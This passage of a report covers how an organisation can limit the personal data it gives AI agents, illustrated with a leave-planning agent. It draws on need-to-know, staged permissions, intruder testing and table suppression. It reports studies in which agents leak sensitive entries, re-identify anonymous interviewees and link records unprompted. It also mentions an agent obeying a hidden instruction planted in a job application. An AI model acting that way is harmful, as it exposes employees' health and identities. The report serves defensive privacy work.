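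Even that result leaves almost half the tasks either unfinished or finished with unnecessary access. If the personnel department gives the leave-planning agent one tool for reading absence dates and another for opening full records, it should expect the agent to open full records sometimes, particularly when the first tool is slow. It is safer to give the agent only the tool for reading absence dates.

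### When necessary and sensitive information arrive together

Narrow tools help less when a single search returns emails and notes that mix what the task requires with what the recipient should not see. CI-Work, by Fu and colleagues, tests this situation with 125 office cases. In each case, an agent has to gather material from simulated email, chat, calendars and meetings and send something to a recipient. A case normally contains four essential entries that the message should convey and four sensitive entries that it should leave out. The recipients include superiors, subordinates, peers, people elsewhere in the organisation and outsiders.

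Across nine models, the share of cases in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive entry ranged from 15.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 per cent for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is less impressive because it conveyed only 53 per cent of the essential entries, while Grok-3 conveyed 95 per cent. Agents that conveyed more of the entries the recipient needed generally also leaked more sensitive ones, with a correlation of 0.40 between the two.

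That is a moderate correlation, and the two do not have to rise together. GPT-4.1 conveyed about as much as Grok-3 but disclosed something sensitive roughly half as often, in 25.9 per cent of cases. The trade-off depends partly on how well a model can tell the entries apart, so a better model might convey more and disclose less. Size alone was not enough, since among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more but also leaked more.

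When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, the share of cases with a disclosure fell from 27.8 to 21.3 per cent, but the share of essential entries conveyed also fell, from 93.0 to 81.0 per cent. Asking it to reason about the sender, the recipient and whether each entry was appropriate gave similar protection and preserved slightly more of the useful content. Ordinary user behaviour increased disclosure by more than these instructions reduced it. When the user listed the relevant sources without first checking them for sensitive material, the share of cases with a disclosure nearly doubled, and the agent conveyed less of the essential information.

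In all these cases, the sensitive entries were already in the context, and the agent had to withhold them. This is a strong reason for the custodian to apply need-to-know before retrieval, although Fu and colleagues did not test this. The figures also exclude disclosures in search queries, tool arguments and stored notes, because a second model judged only the agent's final action.

CI-Work simplifies need-to-know by keeping essential and sensitive entries strictly separate, so that the results can be scored. In the leave-planning example, however, one item can be both. The agent needs the dates of a four-month absence to arrange cover, but the dates also suggest that the lawyer is not on holiday.

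### Describing the data instead of supplying them

For some tasks, the agent needs to know how a dataset is organised but does not need the records. People who work with confidential statistics already use two practices that rely on this distinction.

sdcMicro is a widely used software package for disclosure control, and a 2026 addition lets a language model help choose the methods. As Templ (2026), in *AI-Assisted Statistical Disclosure Control with sdcMicro*, explains, the model first suggests which columns are quasi-identifiers. It then proposes several ways to protect the data, such as merging categories or adding noise. The software runs each proposal on a local copy of the file and returns scores for the information lost, and the model uses the scores to suggest improvements. A person has to accept the result before the software applies it.

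The model receives the names and types of the columns, the number of distinct values, the labels of the categories, and overall measures of risk and information loss, but never a record. On a test file of 4,580 records, this information was enough to find a treatment under which every record shared its quasi-identifiers with at least two others, while the software withheld fewer than 1 per cent of the values in those columns. Templ has not yet compared the model's proposals systematically with those of experts.

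Templ warns that column names and category labels can be sensitive too. If the leave file had a column for the reason for absence, the model would receive a list of its categories. A category called "chemotherapy" would usually mean that at least one employee was having chemotherapy, and in a small firm some readers could guess who.

The World Bank's *Safeguarding data* (2026), guidance for analysts who use AI coding assistants, recommends moving the raw data out of the assistant's working folder and leaving a summary file in its place. The assistant writes code from the summary, and the analyst runs the code. The guidance also suggests telling the assistant not to read particular files, but warns that this protection is not absolute because assistants tend to forget instructions. Moving the data is safer, provided that the assistant can't run the code itself. If it can, the code may print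 records on the screen, which would bring them into the assistant's context.

The World Bank's summaries contain more information than sdcMicro sends. For each numerical column, the sample code writes the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. For text columns with 25 or fewer distinct values, it lists how many records have each value, without hiding small counts. Suppose the personnel department ran this code on a file with one row for each person on medical leave and a column for the team. The summary would include the line "Legal, North: 1", which is the cell that could expose an employee. The maximum in a column of absence lengths would usually be one person's exact figure. Because a summary is itself a release, the custodian should check it as a statistical office would check a table.

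These practices suit writing code and choosing methods, because the model mostly needs the file's structure for those tasks. They would suit only part of the leave planner's work. When a manager asks how many people short Sales will be next month, the agent could write a query from the column names, and the department's software could run it and return the number. But the agent needs the actual dates to book a replacement for the lawyer at North.

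### What need-to-know leaves undecided

Applied to the task of arranging cover, need-to-know gives the personnel department clear answers for some fields and incomplete ones for others.

| Information | Does arranging cover require it? | What the department still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for absence | No | Whether the agent could infer it from other fields |
| Count of staff on medical leave | No | Nothing for this task |
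| Absent person's post | Yes | Whether to give the name as well |
| Dates of absence | Yes | Whether exact dates are necessary or weeks would do |
| Hearings to reassign | Yes | What the list suggests about the length and cause of the absence |
| Messages about handovers | Partly | How to separate the useful sentences from the rest |

The rule works well for the first two rows. The agent can arrange cover without knowing the reason for absence, so the department withholds it and doesn't have to decide how to disguise it. The department withholds the whole medical-leave table because the agent doesn't need that either. If the department is unsure about a field, it can run a trial without it and see whether the agent still does its job.

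The dates are less straightforward because tasks differ in how precise a date they require. A staffing company needs an exact start date for a contract, but a manager planning next year's budget may need only the month. A custodian could write need-to-know rules that specify this precision, and a rule such as "give the month of return" is in effect an instruction to coarsen the date. The permission systems that researchers have tested decide only whether an agent may use a tool or open a source, as Noyan's single permission for reading a database shows.

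The rule is weakest at limiting what the permitted fields reveal in combination. In the earlier example, the lawyer's routine hinted at a health problem. Arranging cover requires the Tuesday absences and the reassigned hearings, and allocating parking would require the request for a space near the door. Each item passes the test for its own task, but together they suggest medical treatment. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation, so this is a recognised shortcoming of permission systems in general.

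Need-to-know can also fail to protect someone when the task requires the revealing figure. Suppose the firm now asks the agent to prepare figures on medical leave by department and site for its insurer. The task requires the table, including the 1 for Legal at North, so need-to-know gives no reason to withhold that count. Disclosure control does, because a count of one can expose a person whatever the table is for. The department could ask whether the insurer would accept totals for each site, 20 and 28, which protect the lawyer much better.

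Need-to-know is a poor substitute for disclosure control, but it is a useful first step. It removes whole fields with little effort and leaves less data for the statistical methods to treat. Disclosure control doesn't determine whether the task requires a field, so a statistician using it alone could carefully coarsen a field that the agent had no reason to receive.

### When the agent's needs are not known in advance

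The main practical objection to need-to-know is that nobody can list what an agent will need before it starts. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps. A developer can list the permissions an app needs because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be different. For example, a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project, which requires access to that issue and its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, and the old permissions no longer fit. Zhou and Zhang add that the agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants authority, because the agent may discover what it needs only from intermediate results.

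The usual answer is to release information in stages. The personnel department could begin by supplying posts and absence dates. If the agent found that the absent lawyer had a hearing in a specialist court, it could then request the qualifications of the lawyers who were free that day. If it found a blank return date and asked why, the department could reply "arrange cover until 30 June" without giving the reason. Staging has an advantage over a single release here because the department can tell the agent what it needs to know without supplying the field it requested.

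Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a detailed version of staged access called "elastic least privilege", which they have not yet tested in practice. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Extra permissions expire, and each uses up part of a budget that refills over time. They use more of the budget as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as sensitive data, untrusted input and a channel to the outside. When one of those three is present, any extra permission uses 1.5 times as much of the budget, and when two are present, 3 times as much. The system refuses any permission that would add the third. If the leave-planning agent had read both absence records and job applications from strangers in one session, it could not send external email in that session. The department could instead use separate sessions for the two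 jobs, so that an agent following a hidden instruction in an application would have no absence records to send.

The weighting is too crude to replace a judgement about detail. It gives every read the same basic weight and records sensitivity only as a label that is present or absent. A request for one return date would therefore get the same weight as a request for a full medical history if both carried the label.

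Staged access also takes time and attention. If the department used a classifier like Noyan's to make the first grant, about a fifth of tasks would stop for a further request or fail. Someone has to judge the requests, and people tend to approve them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those approvals may have been correct, but a reviewer who approves nearly everything is unlikely to examine each request closely. The elastic proposal would group requests to reduce the reviewer's work, and in its worked example the owner makes one decision instead of 22.

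Information that an agent has already read, such as a medical note, stays in its context after the permission to read it ends. The elastic proposal therefore keeps the restrictions in force until the system discards the whole context. This is safer, but the agent loses any useful work the context held, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe of resetting an agent between tasks.

The department's refusals can also disclose information. If it tells the agent that one absence is a holiday and another a training course, but refuses to explain a third, the refusal suggests that the third is medical. To prevent this, the department would have to refuse every request for a reason, including the harmless ones.

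## Estimating the disclosure risk of the remaining information

Applying need-to-know reduces the material the personnel department supplies, but what remains may still reveal why someone is away. The department therefore has to estimate how much a candidate context, the set of files and messages it is considering supplying, would disclose. *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (Hawes, Brassell and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches: calculating risk from properties of the data, or simulating an attack and measuring how often it succeeds. Calculation is quick and suits tables, but emails and notes usually need a simulated attack, which language-model agents have made much cheaper to run.

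### Minimum counts

A minimum-count threshold treats a table cell as unsafe if it covers fewer than a set number of people. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), guidance for British government statisticians, describes counts of one and two as usually risky. With a threshold of three, the medical-leave table has one unsafe cell, Legal at North. With a threshold of ten, only Sales at North and Engineering at South are safe. A zero can also be disclosive, because colleagues can infer that anyone missing from that team is away for a reason other than illness.

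A table of amounts needs a further check, because one person can account for nearly all of a cell's total. Suppose three employees received £30,000, £2,000 and £1,000 in sick pay, and the table gives the total of £33,000. The employee who received £2,000 can subtract that from the total and conclude that the largest payment was at most £31,000, which is within 4 per cent of the truth. The p% rule guards against this by requiring that the amount left after subtracting the largest few contributions from the total be at least a chosen percentage of the largest one. In this example, subtracting the two largest payments leaves £1,000, which is less than the £3,000 that a 10 per cent rule would require.

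The guidance advises offices to keep these settings secret because revealing them weakens the protection. For the same reason, the department should apply such rules in its own software and not write them into the agent's instructions, which the agent might repeat.

### Unique records

A record is unique in the sample if no other record in the released data has the same combination of quasi-identifiers. It is unique in the population if nobody else in the whole group the data came from has that combination. A person whose record is unique only in the sample may still be protected. For example, a survey file may contain only one widowed vet aged 34, but if the country has a dozen, an intruder can't tell which of them answered the survey.

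However, population uniqueness is common. *ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues) cites an estimate that gender, date of birth and five-digit postcode together single out 87 per cent of people in the United States. Those three details linked the governor of Massachusetts to his supposedly anonymous medical records.

If a person is unique in the sample, similar people elsewhere in the population do not protect them from an intruder who knows that they are in the data. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys*, administrative data usually cover most of the eligible population, so a reader can assume that an eligible person is included. Personnel records are administrative data. Suppose the leave-planning agent retrieves 20 absence records, and only one concerns a lawyer over fifty. Even if the firm employs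 four such lawyers, a colleague who knows which of them is away can tell whose record it is. For readers inside the firm, the department should therefore treat a record that is unique among those retrieved as unique in the whole firm.

### k-anonymity and l-diversity

A file is *k*-anonymous if at least *k* records share each combination of quasi-identifiers that appears in it. The value of *k* is the size of the smallest group of records that share a combination. If *k* is 5, an intruder who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers cannot narrow the search below five records, and has at most a one-in-five chance of picking the right one at random.

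This limits identity disclosure but not attribute disclosure. Suppose the department prepares a file of medical absences in which department, site and age band are the quasi-identifiers. Three of its groups look like this:

| Group | Records | Reasons for leave | Different reasons | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, North, 30–39 | 5 | Stress (5) | 1 | 100% |
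| Engineering, South, 30–39 | 6 | Stress (5), surgery (1) | 2 | 83% |
| Sales, North, 40–49 | 5 | Stress (2), surgery (2), back injury (1) | 3 | 40% |

Every group has at least five records, so *k* is 5. But an intruder who knows that a certain engineer in her thirties is on medical leave from North still learns that the reason is stress, because all five records that could be hers list stress. Machanavajjhala and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack.

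Such groups can arise by chance. Machanavajjhala and colleagues imagine 60,000 records divided into groups of five, with three equally common sensitive values that are unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. The probability that all five records in a group have the same value is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would be uniform, exposing some 740 people. Larger groups would make this rarer. But as *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* (2009) points out, raising *k* can't eliminate the problem, because k-anonymity doesn't limit how often a sensitive value appears in a group. For example, if a whole team is off with stress after the same failed project, adding more of its members to a group wouldn't hide why any of them is absent.

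Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity as a remedy. It requires each group to contain at least *l* "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute, which in the simplest version means *l* different values. The engineers at North have only one, so the file fails for any *l* above 1. The engineers at South have two, but a guess of stress would still be right five times out of six. Stricter versions therefore also require the values to be spread more evenly. The custodian also has to consider what the values mean, since three different psychiatric diagnoses count as three values but all reveal a psychiatric illness.

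Even a well-mixed group may not protect someone from an intruder with outside knowledge. *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2007) gives the example of a married couple, Charlie and Hannah, who are both taken to hospital. From the published table, a neighbour would estimate a 2/5 probability that Charlie has flu. The neighbour also knows that Hannah was vaccinated against flu and Charlie was not, which raises the probability to 10/19. l-diversity does not guard against knowledge that connects two people in this way. An agent that has read a team's messages could have a lot of this knowledge, such as that two people shared an office before both fell ill.

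### Why these counts suit tables better than text

To calculate *k*, the custodian first has to list the quasi-identifiers. In a table they are columns, but in an email almost any detail could be one. A message about "the hearing in the patents court" might identify a lawyer as surely as a job title would. If the department treated every phrase as a quasi-identifier, nearly every message would be unique and have a *k* of 1, so *k* would no longer separate dangerous messages from harmless ones.

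Removing obvious identifiers does not reliably prevent re-identification. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, applied standard masking software to 143 interview transcripts whose speakers at least one agent had already identified. The software removed names of people, places and organisations, which changed 0.42 per cent of the characters. The average identification rate across 12 model configurations fell only from 75.1 to 62.0 per cent, and for 85.3 per cent of the transcripts, at least one configuration still identified the speaker. The remaining clues lay in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned alongside a project and a period of time. Researchers have tested more thorough rewriting, including a method called AURA, on similar interviews.

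A simpler reason *k* is also of limited use for the leave planner is that the agent often needs the absent person's name to arrange cover, so the department can't hide that person in a group of five. It has to find out how confidently someone could infer the reason for a named person's absence, and the most direct way is to have someone try.

### The intruder test

In an intruder test, a custodian gives the proposed release to a capable tester, asks the tester to infer protected facts, and counts how many inferences are correct. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes a test that the ONS ran before publishing its census tables. The testers tried to find themselves, people they knew and people they had read about in public sources, and to learn something new about them. They could also start from an unusual entry in a table and search for the person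 behind it. They stated how confident they were in each claim.

The ONS expected that some claims might be correct. It had swapped some households between areas, so a count of one might refer to a real resident or to somebody from elsewhere. Its policy required "sufficient uncertainty", which Tudor and colleagues took to mean that, at a minimum, most claims should be incorrect.

A legal dispute had shown why such evidence was useful. The Department of Health had refused to release abortion figures below a threshold of ten, and in 2011 the High Court found its rules overly cautious in some circumstances. Tudor and colleagues report that the department's lack of practical evidence that anyone could be identified was key to the decision. A firm is unlikely to have to defend its thresholds in court, but it could use a test to check whether a rule is too strict or too lax.

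### Subtracting what testers could have guessed

The number of correct inferences is misleading by itself, because some would have been correct without the release. Hawes and colleagues note that 90 per cent of Maine's population in the 2020 census was non-Hispanic White. Anyone who knows this can guess a randomly chosen resident's race and ethnicity with 90 per cent accuracy, without any information from that person's census form. An intruder test therefore needs the same comparison as Dalenius's definition of disclosure:

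added risk = share correct with the release − share correct without it

Suppose the department selects 40 past absences and asks testers whether each was medical. Testers who have only the office calendar classify 24 correctly, or 60 per cent. Testers who also have the candidate context classify 34 correctly, or 85 per cent, so the context raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. If both groups had scored 60 per cent, there would be no evidence that withholding the context would protect anyone. Both groups need the same background knowledge and tools, or the difference in their scores will partly reflect those.

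Some of the 25 points may come from general patterns, such as most long absences at North being medical. Hawes and colleagues would count an inference as a disclosure risk only if it depends on information leaking from the person's own record. To separate the two kinds of inference, the department could rerun the test with only the target's material removed from the context. It should still take both kinds seriously, because a correct guess about an illness may harm an employee however the agent reached it.

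The department should record how sure testers were of each answer, as well as whether they were right. The ICO does not regard an educated guess as a disclosure of personal data, even if it turns out to be right, because there must be some certainty that the information is about a particular person. A tester who is right about half the time, but nearly always right when certain, is a greater risk than their average accuracy suggests.

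### What agents achieved on real interviews

Language-model agents can now act as the testers. The best-known trials used 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details. Of these interviews, 125 were with scientists.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 24 scientist interviews that mentioned a published work. Agents with web search linked six of them to specific works. Some of these were theses, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee, while others narrowed the possibilities to a list of co-authors. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it considered the redaction a courtesy and not a privacy safeguard.

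Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent gave names for 11, and they judged nine of the names correct and two wrong. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, confirmed six of the scientists' identities but could not tell whether these were the six that Li had found.

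Wen and Li had the agent try to identify the interviewee in all 1,250 interviews. On the first pass, it reported a candidate with high confidence for 124 of them. Sixty of these candidates were the published dataset itself and three were businesses, which left 61 named individuals. Wen and Li then repeated the search up to four times for each case and generally accepted a match only if the same person appeared in at least three runs, twice with high confidence. They accepted 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent of the interviews, including a few cases that emerged later.

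The success rates vary so much largely because the studies divided by different totals. Li's six matches are 25 per cent of the interviews attempted but 4.8 per cent of all 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues' nine matches are 27 per cent of those they selected and 7.2 per cent of all the scientists. Wen and Li included many people in other occupations and found a higher rate among scientists than in the general workforce.

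These figures are all uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic has the right answers. Both Li and Lermen et al. compared the details by hand, which can expose contradictions but can't prove a match. Repeating a search shows whether an agent is consistent, but the agent could make the same mistake each time. The drop from 124 candidates to 43 is a good reason not to treat an agent's first confident answer as a disclosure.

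### Tests with known answers

To measure accuracy properly, researchers need to know the correct answers. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. These users had chosen to reveal who they were, so they had probably been less careful than people trying to stay anonymous. The share correctly named is therefore likely to be lower for ordinary anonymous accounts.

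In another of their experiments, the system started from a LinkedIn profile and had to find the same person's Hacker News account. Among 1,000 accounts, it found 68.3 per cent of the matches while keeping 90 per cent of its answers correct. Among 89,000 accounts, it still found 55.2 per cent. Having 89 times as many people to hide among gave little extra protection, because few of the additional people resembled the target in every detail.

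Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best model configurations identified between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of these people. Three models identified 15 to 28 per cent without any web search, using only what they had learned in training, so cutting off an agent's internet access would not remove all its outside knowledge. Averaged across the configurations, agents confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of professors but 6 per cent of actors, perhaps because public records describe each professor's work in such specific terms. A firm might similarly find that its lawyers, who appear in court listings, are easier to recognise than its sales staff. Wen and Li warn that the people in their sample, about whom so much is public, do not represent the population.

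Ko and colleagues compared agents with an older statistical method on the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings that Netflix published without names. They gave each method a few of one user's ratings, slightly altered, and tested whether it could identify that user among 1,000. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 to 60.2 per cent for the older method. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time, so whether an agent beat the older method depended on the model.

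The study's most important result for a custodian came from the InferLink benchmark. In each case, the agent received two small tables, one with the identities removed, that had exactly one person in common. The user asked an ordinary analytical question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person across the tables in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the type of clue, although the user had not asked it to identify anyone. GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 per cent. The leave-planning agent could similarly connect an unnamed medical record to a calendar entry while answering a manager's routine question.

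An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude 4.5's average rate on these ordinary questions from 77 to 7 per cent, while its score for completing the task fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. But the tables were artificial, with ten records each and a guaranteed match. Real files contain people with similar details and often have no match, so these rates don't show how often a working agent would identify someone by accident.

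### Running a test on the leave planner's context

Most of these studies measured whether an agent could name an anonymous person, but the department mainly wants to know whether an agent could infer why a named person is away. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models inferred facts such as location, occupation and income from people's writing. This makes the ability plausible, but it is not direct evidence about absences from work. The success rate of blind guessing also matters more for the department, because a guess that an absence is medical may often be right, whereas a guess at one person among thousands is almost always wrong.

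The department would therefore learn more from a test on its own material. It could use past absences whose reasons it knows, and give the agent the same files, messages and tools it would have in normal use. The tester also sees the data. The ONS used its own staff and contractors because anyone who saw the unpublished census tables needed security clearance. For the same reason, the department should not send real absence records to an outside model that it hasn't approved to receive them. It could use invented records instead, though these may lack the incidental details that reveal why someone was absent.

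The test should cover more than the agent's final answers. When Wen and Li told agents not to identify anyone, the average identification rate on the 143 transcripts fell from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. Yet in 37 per cent of cases where an agent withheld a name, the correct name had already appeared in its search results. At the invented firm, a technician reading the logs could see a name that the agent had withheld from the manager who asked the question.

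A small test can give false reassurance. If testers fail to infer the reason for any of 30 absences, the true success rate could still be almost 10 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The published studies have the same uncertainty. Even if Li's 24 interviews were a random sample of similar ones, six successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 45 per cent.

An attack may also fail only because the model running it was weak. The department should test with the strongest model it can safely run, even if the leave planner itself uses a cheaper one, because an intruder who obtains the agent's notes can analyse them with a different model. It should try several models if possible, given how much GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 differed on the film ratings.

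### Why a risk estimate expires

Hawes and colleagues warn that a low success rate in a simulated attack applies only to that attack, under its assumptions and at that time. Wen and Li's results suggest that such a rate can quickly become outdated. On the same 143 transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, used web search and identified 42.0 per cent of the speakers. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified between 86.0 and 95.1 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it did. Differences other than age, such as the models' size, may explain some of the gap, but a custodian who had tested only the older model would have badly underestimated the risk 15 months later.

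The risk can also grow without a better model if new outside information becomes available. Li points out that some interviewees described papers that had not yet been published, and that these interviewees could become identifiable once the papers were. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that released similar statistics about a programme for three years and refused to release them in the fourth. By then the programme had fewer participants, a prominent event had given people more reason to identify them, and the press had published more about it.

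The department should record the date of each estimate and the models, tools and background information the testers used. It should repeat the test when a substantially stronger model appears and whenever it revises its description of the release. A fixed review date is also sensible, because the department may not notice every relevant change outside the firm.

Repeating the test protects only data that the department can still withhold or delete. If a log or a provider's archive keeps an absence record for five years, an intruder in the fifth year can analyse it with whatever model is available then. The department can't test against that model today, so it would be safer deleting such copies as soon as it no longer needs them and supplying less detail where it can't control how long they are kept.

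## Withholding information and preventing its recovery

If a test shows that a candidate context reveals too much, the simplest remedy is suppression, which means withholding some of it. However, someone can often work out what is missing from what remains, so statisticians suppress data in two stages. Primary suppression removes the unsafe values. Complementary suppression then removes some harmless values so that nobody can use them to calculate the unsafe ones. In a table, statisticians can calculate how much uncertainty the remaining figures leave about the suppressed ones. They can't do this for emails and notes, although researchers have begun to measure how well redaction works.

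### Deciding which values are unsafe

Primary suppression of counts usually uses a minimum threshold. With a threshold of five, the medical-leave table has one unsafe cell, the count of 1 for Legal at North.

A minimum count is not enough to protect sums, as the sick-pay example showed. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the handbook by Hundepool and colleagues, gives the example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which accounts for 99 per cent of the turnover. The regional total would pass any ordinary minimum count, but anyone who knows which company dominates can use it as a close estimate of that company's turnover.

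A dominance rule catches this case by treating a cell as unsafe if its *n* largest contributors together account for more than *k* per cent of the total. But if the rule is applied only to the largest contributor, it can pass a cell that lets the second largest closely estimate the largest contribution. Suppose a cell totals 100,000 and its two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The largest is only 50 per cent of the total, so the cell passes a 90 per cent limit. The second company can still subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that its rival contributed at most 51,000, which is within 2 per cent of the true figure.

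The p% rule tests for exactly this calculation. A dominance rule that adds up the two largest contributions also guards against it, but sometimes hides more than necessary. In a cell totalling 110,000, where the two largest companies contribute 52,000 and 50,000, the smaller of the two could estimate its rival's figure only as 60,000, which is 15.4 per cent too high. A 10 per cent rule would publish that cell. The corresponding dominance rule would hide it, because the two companies together exceed its limit of 90.9 per cent of the total. The handbook chapter recommends the p% rule because it avoids this unnecessary hiding.

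### How the hidden count comes back

Suppose the personnel department hides only the cell for Legal at North. Anyone can restore it from its row, since 9 − 8 = 1, or from its column, since 20 − 12 − 7 = 1. Hiding the other Legal cell as well blocks the first calculation but not the second. The department has to hide at least one more cell in the row and one more in the column, and each of those needs a hidden partner too. The smallest pattern that keeps all the totals is a rectangle of four cells:

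| Department | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Engineering | hidden | hidden | 18 |
| Legal | hidden | hidden | 9 |
| Site total | 20 | 28 | 48 |

Let *t* be the count for Legal at North. The totals then fix the other three hidden counts:

- Legal at South is 9 − *t*.
- Engineering at North is 8 − *t*.
- Engineering at South is 10 + *t*.

None of these can be negative, so *t* can be any whole number from 0 to 8. For larger tables, a computer finds the ends of the range by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of equations and limits allows.

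The department also has to decide whether that range is wide enough. *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack* (Cox, 2009) describes a protection interval, which contains every estimate too close to the true value to be safe. A suppression pattern protects a cell if the range that readers can calculate covers the whole interval. For counts with a threshold of five, a typical rule treats everything between 0 and 5 as unsafe. The range from 0 to 8 covers that interval, so the pattern protects the cell.

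The same pattern may protect the count too little if the numbers are different. In a four-cell rectangle, the protected count can rise only until one of the other hidden cells in its row or column reaches zero. Here those cells contain 8 and 7, so the 1 could rise by 7, to 8. If only three engineers at North had been on medical leave, the range of 0 to 4 would have been too narrow, so the department would have needed another pattern.

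### What outside knowledge takes away

The range from 0 to 8 applies only to a reader who knows nothing except the table. Because all four hidden counts depend on *t*, anyone who learns one of them can calculate the rest. A manager who knows that seven engineers at North are on medical leave can subtract 7 from 8 to get 1 for Legal, then work out both counts for South. The leave-planning agent could do the same if it had read the manager's email complaining about having seven people off sick. Cox adds that an intruder may be able to estimate a harmless hidden cell from figures the office published in earlier years.

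Colleagues can narrow the range in other ways. Anyone who knows that Legal has six staff at North can reduce it to 0 to 6, and a colleague who sees a single empty desk there can reduce it to 0 or 1. Suppression still works against that colleague, because the table no longer helps them tell whether the absence is medical.

However, this protection can fail if the colleague knows the rule for hiding counts. Suppose the department hides counts from 1 to 4 but publishes zeros. If the count for Legal at North were 0, the other three hidden counts would be 9, 8 and 10, and the department would have had no reason to hide anything. The colleague can therefore rule out 0, which leaves 1. If the department also treated zeros as unsafe, the colleague could not tell whether the count was 0 or 1.

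Real data users also draw conclusions from gaps. In CDC WONDER, an American database of health statistics, a suppressed number of deaths means the true count is between one and nine. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) replaces each suppressed count with the expected value from its statistical model, given that range. This is sensible in research, but an intruder could use the same method.

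Replacing the gaps with ranges can reveal more than leaving them blank. Some offices assume that an intruder can already estimate every value to within a certain percentage above or below the truth. Cox proves that if an office calculates exact ranges on that assumption and publishes them, the true value is always the midpoint of its range.

### Hiding as little as possible

Complementary suppression removes figures that were safe to publish, so an office wants to lose as little as possible. Cox writes this as an optimisation problem. Each cell *k* has a cost *c*ₖ, and *z*ₖ is 1 if the office hides the cell and 0 if it does not. The office looks for the pattern that minimises:

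*c*₁*z*₁ + *c*₂*z*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*z*ₙ

The pattern must also protect every sensitive cell. If a cell's true value is *a* and the required margin is *r*, there must be two complete tables that agree with every published figure, one in which the cell is at most *a* − *r* and one in which it is at least *a* + *r*.

Each cell's cost represents how much it matters to lose that cell. If every cell has the same cost, the department could hide either the Sales cells or the Engineering cells, since both patterns hide four cells. It could also hide the 1 together with the totals for Legal, for North and for the whole firm, which is also four cells but removes the figures that most readers want. If each cell's cost is its count, Engineering is a better choice than Sales because the pattern hides 27 absences instead of 30. *Magnitude tabular data* reports that equal costs often lead to the suppression of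 many large cells, and that costs based on cell values or numbers of contributors work better in practice.

Someone who chooses the cells by eye can leave a hidden value recoverable, even if every hidden cell has another in its row and another in its column. Cox gives a table like this in which the hidden cells in the first two rows add up to 19. All but one of them also appear in two columns whose hidden cells add up to 18, so the remaining cell must be 1. A computer can detect such mistakes, but finding the safe pattern that loses the least information is much harder. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the problem as strongly NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, although two-dimensional tables have a structure that makes checking easier.

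The losses can also be severe. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suppresses more than 60 per cent of the over 3.6 million cells in its tables on employment and wages at individual American workplaces, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025). Even so, if one state publishes additional figures, someone could use them to recover hidden values for businesses in another state. The method also protects only against intruders who add, subtract and multiply the published figures, not against those who make statistical estimates. An agent could exploit both weaknesses, since it may have read other files and can make such estimates.

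### From tables to text

Suppose the department deletes a diagnosis from a lawyer's absence record. The agent could still infer it from the name of a drug on an expense claim, the address of a clinic in a taxi booking or a calendar entry that reads "infusion, 10 am". Deleting the diagnosis is only the primary suppression, and the department also has to remove any other information that implies it.

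Statisticians deal with a simpler version of this problem when two tables share a cell. Hiding the cell in one table doesn't protect it if the other still shows it. A common procedure is to protect one table, hide the same cells in the tables linked to it, and repeat until every table is safe. Similarly, after removing the clinic's address from the taxi booking, the department could look for it in the calendar, the lawyer's emails and the agent's stored notes.

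*Total Protection of Analytic Invariant Information in Cross Tabulated Tables* distinguishes detection, which is determining whether an adversary can deduce something about a table's hidden cells, from protection, which is finding the fewest additional cells the publisher can hide to prevent this. Both problems also apply to text. The department can search for items that imply the diagnosis, remove them, and then use an intruder test to estimate how much uncertainty remains.

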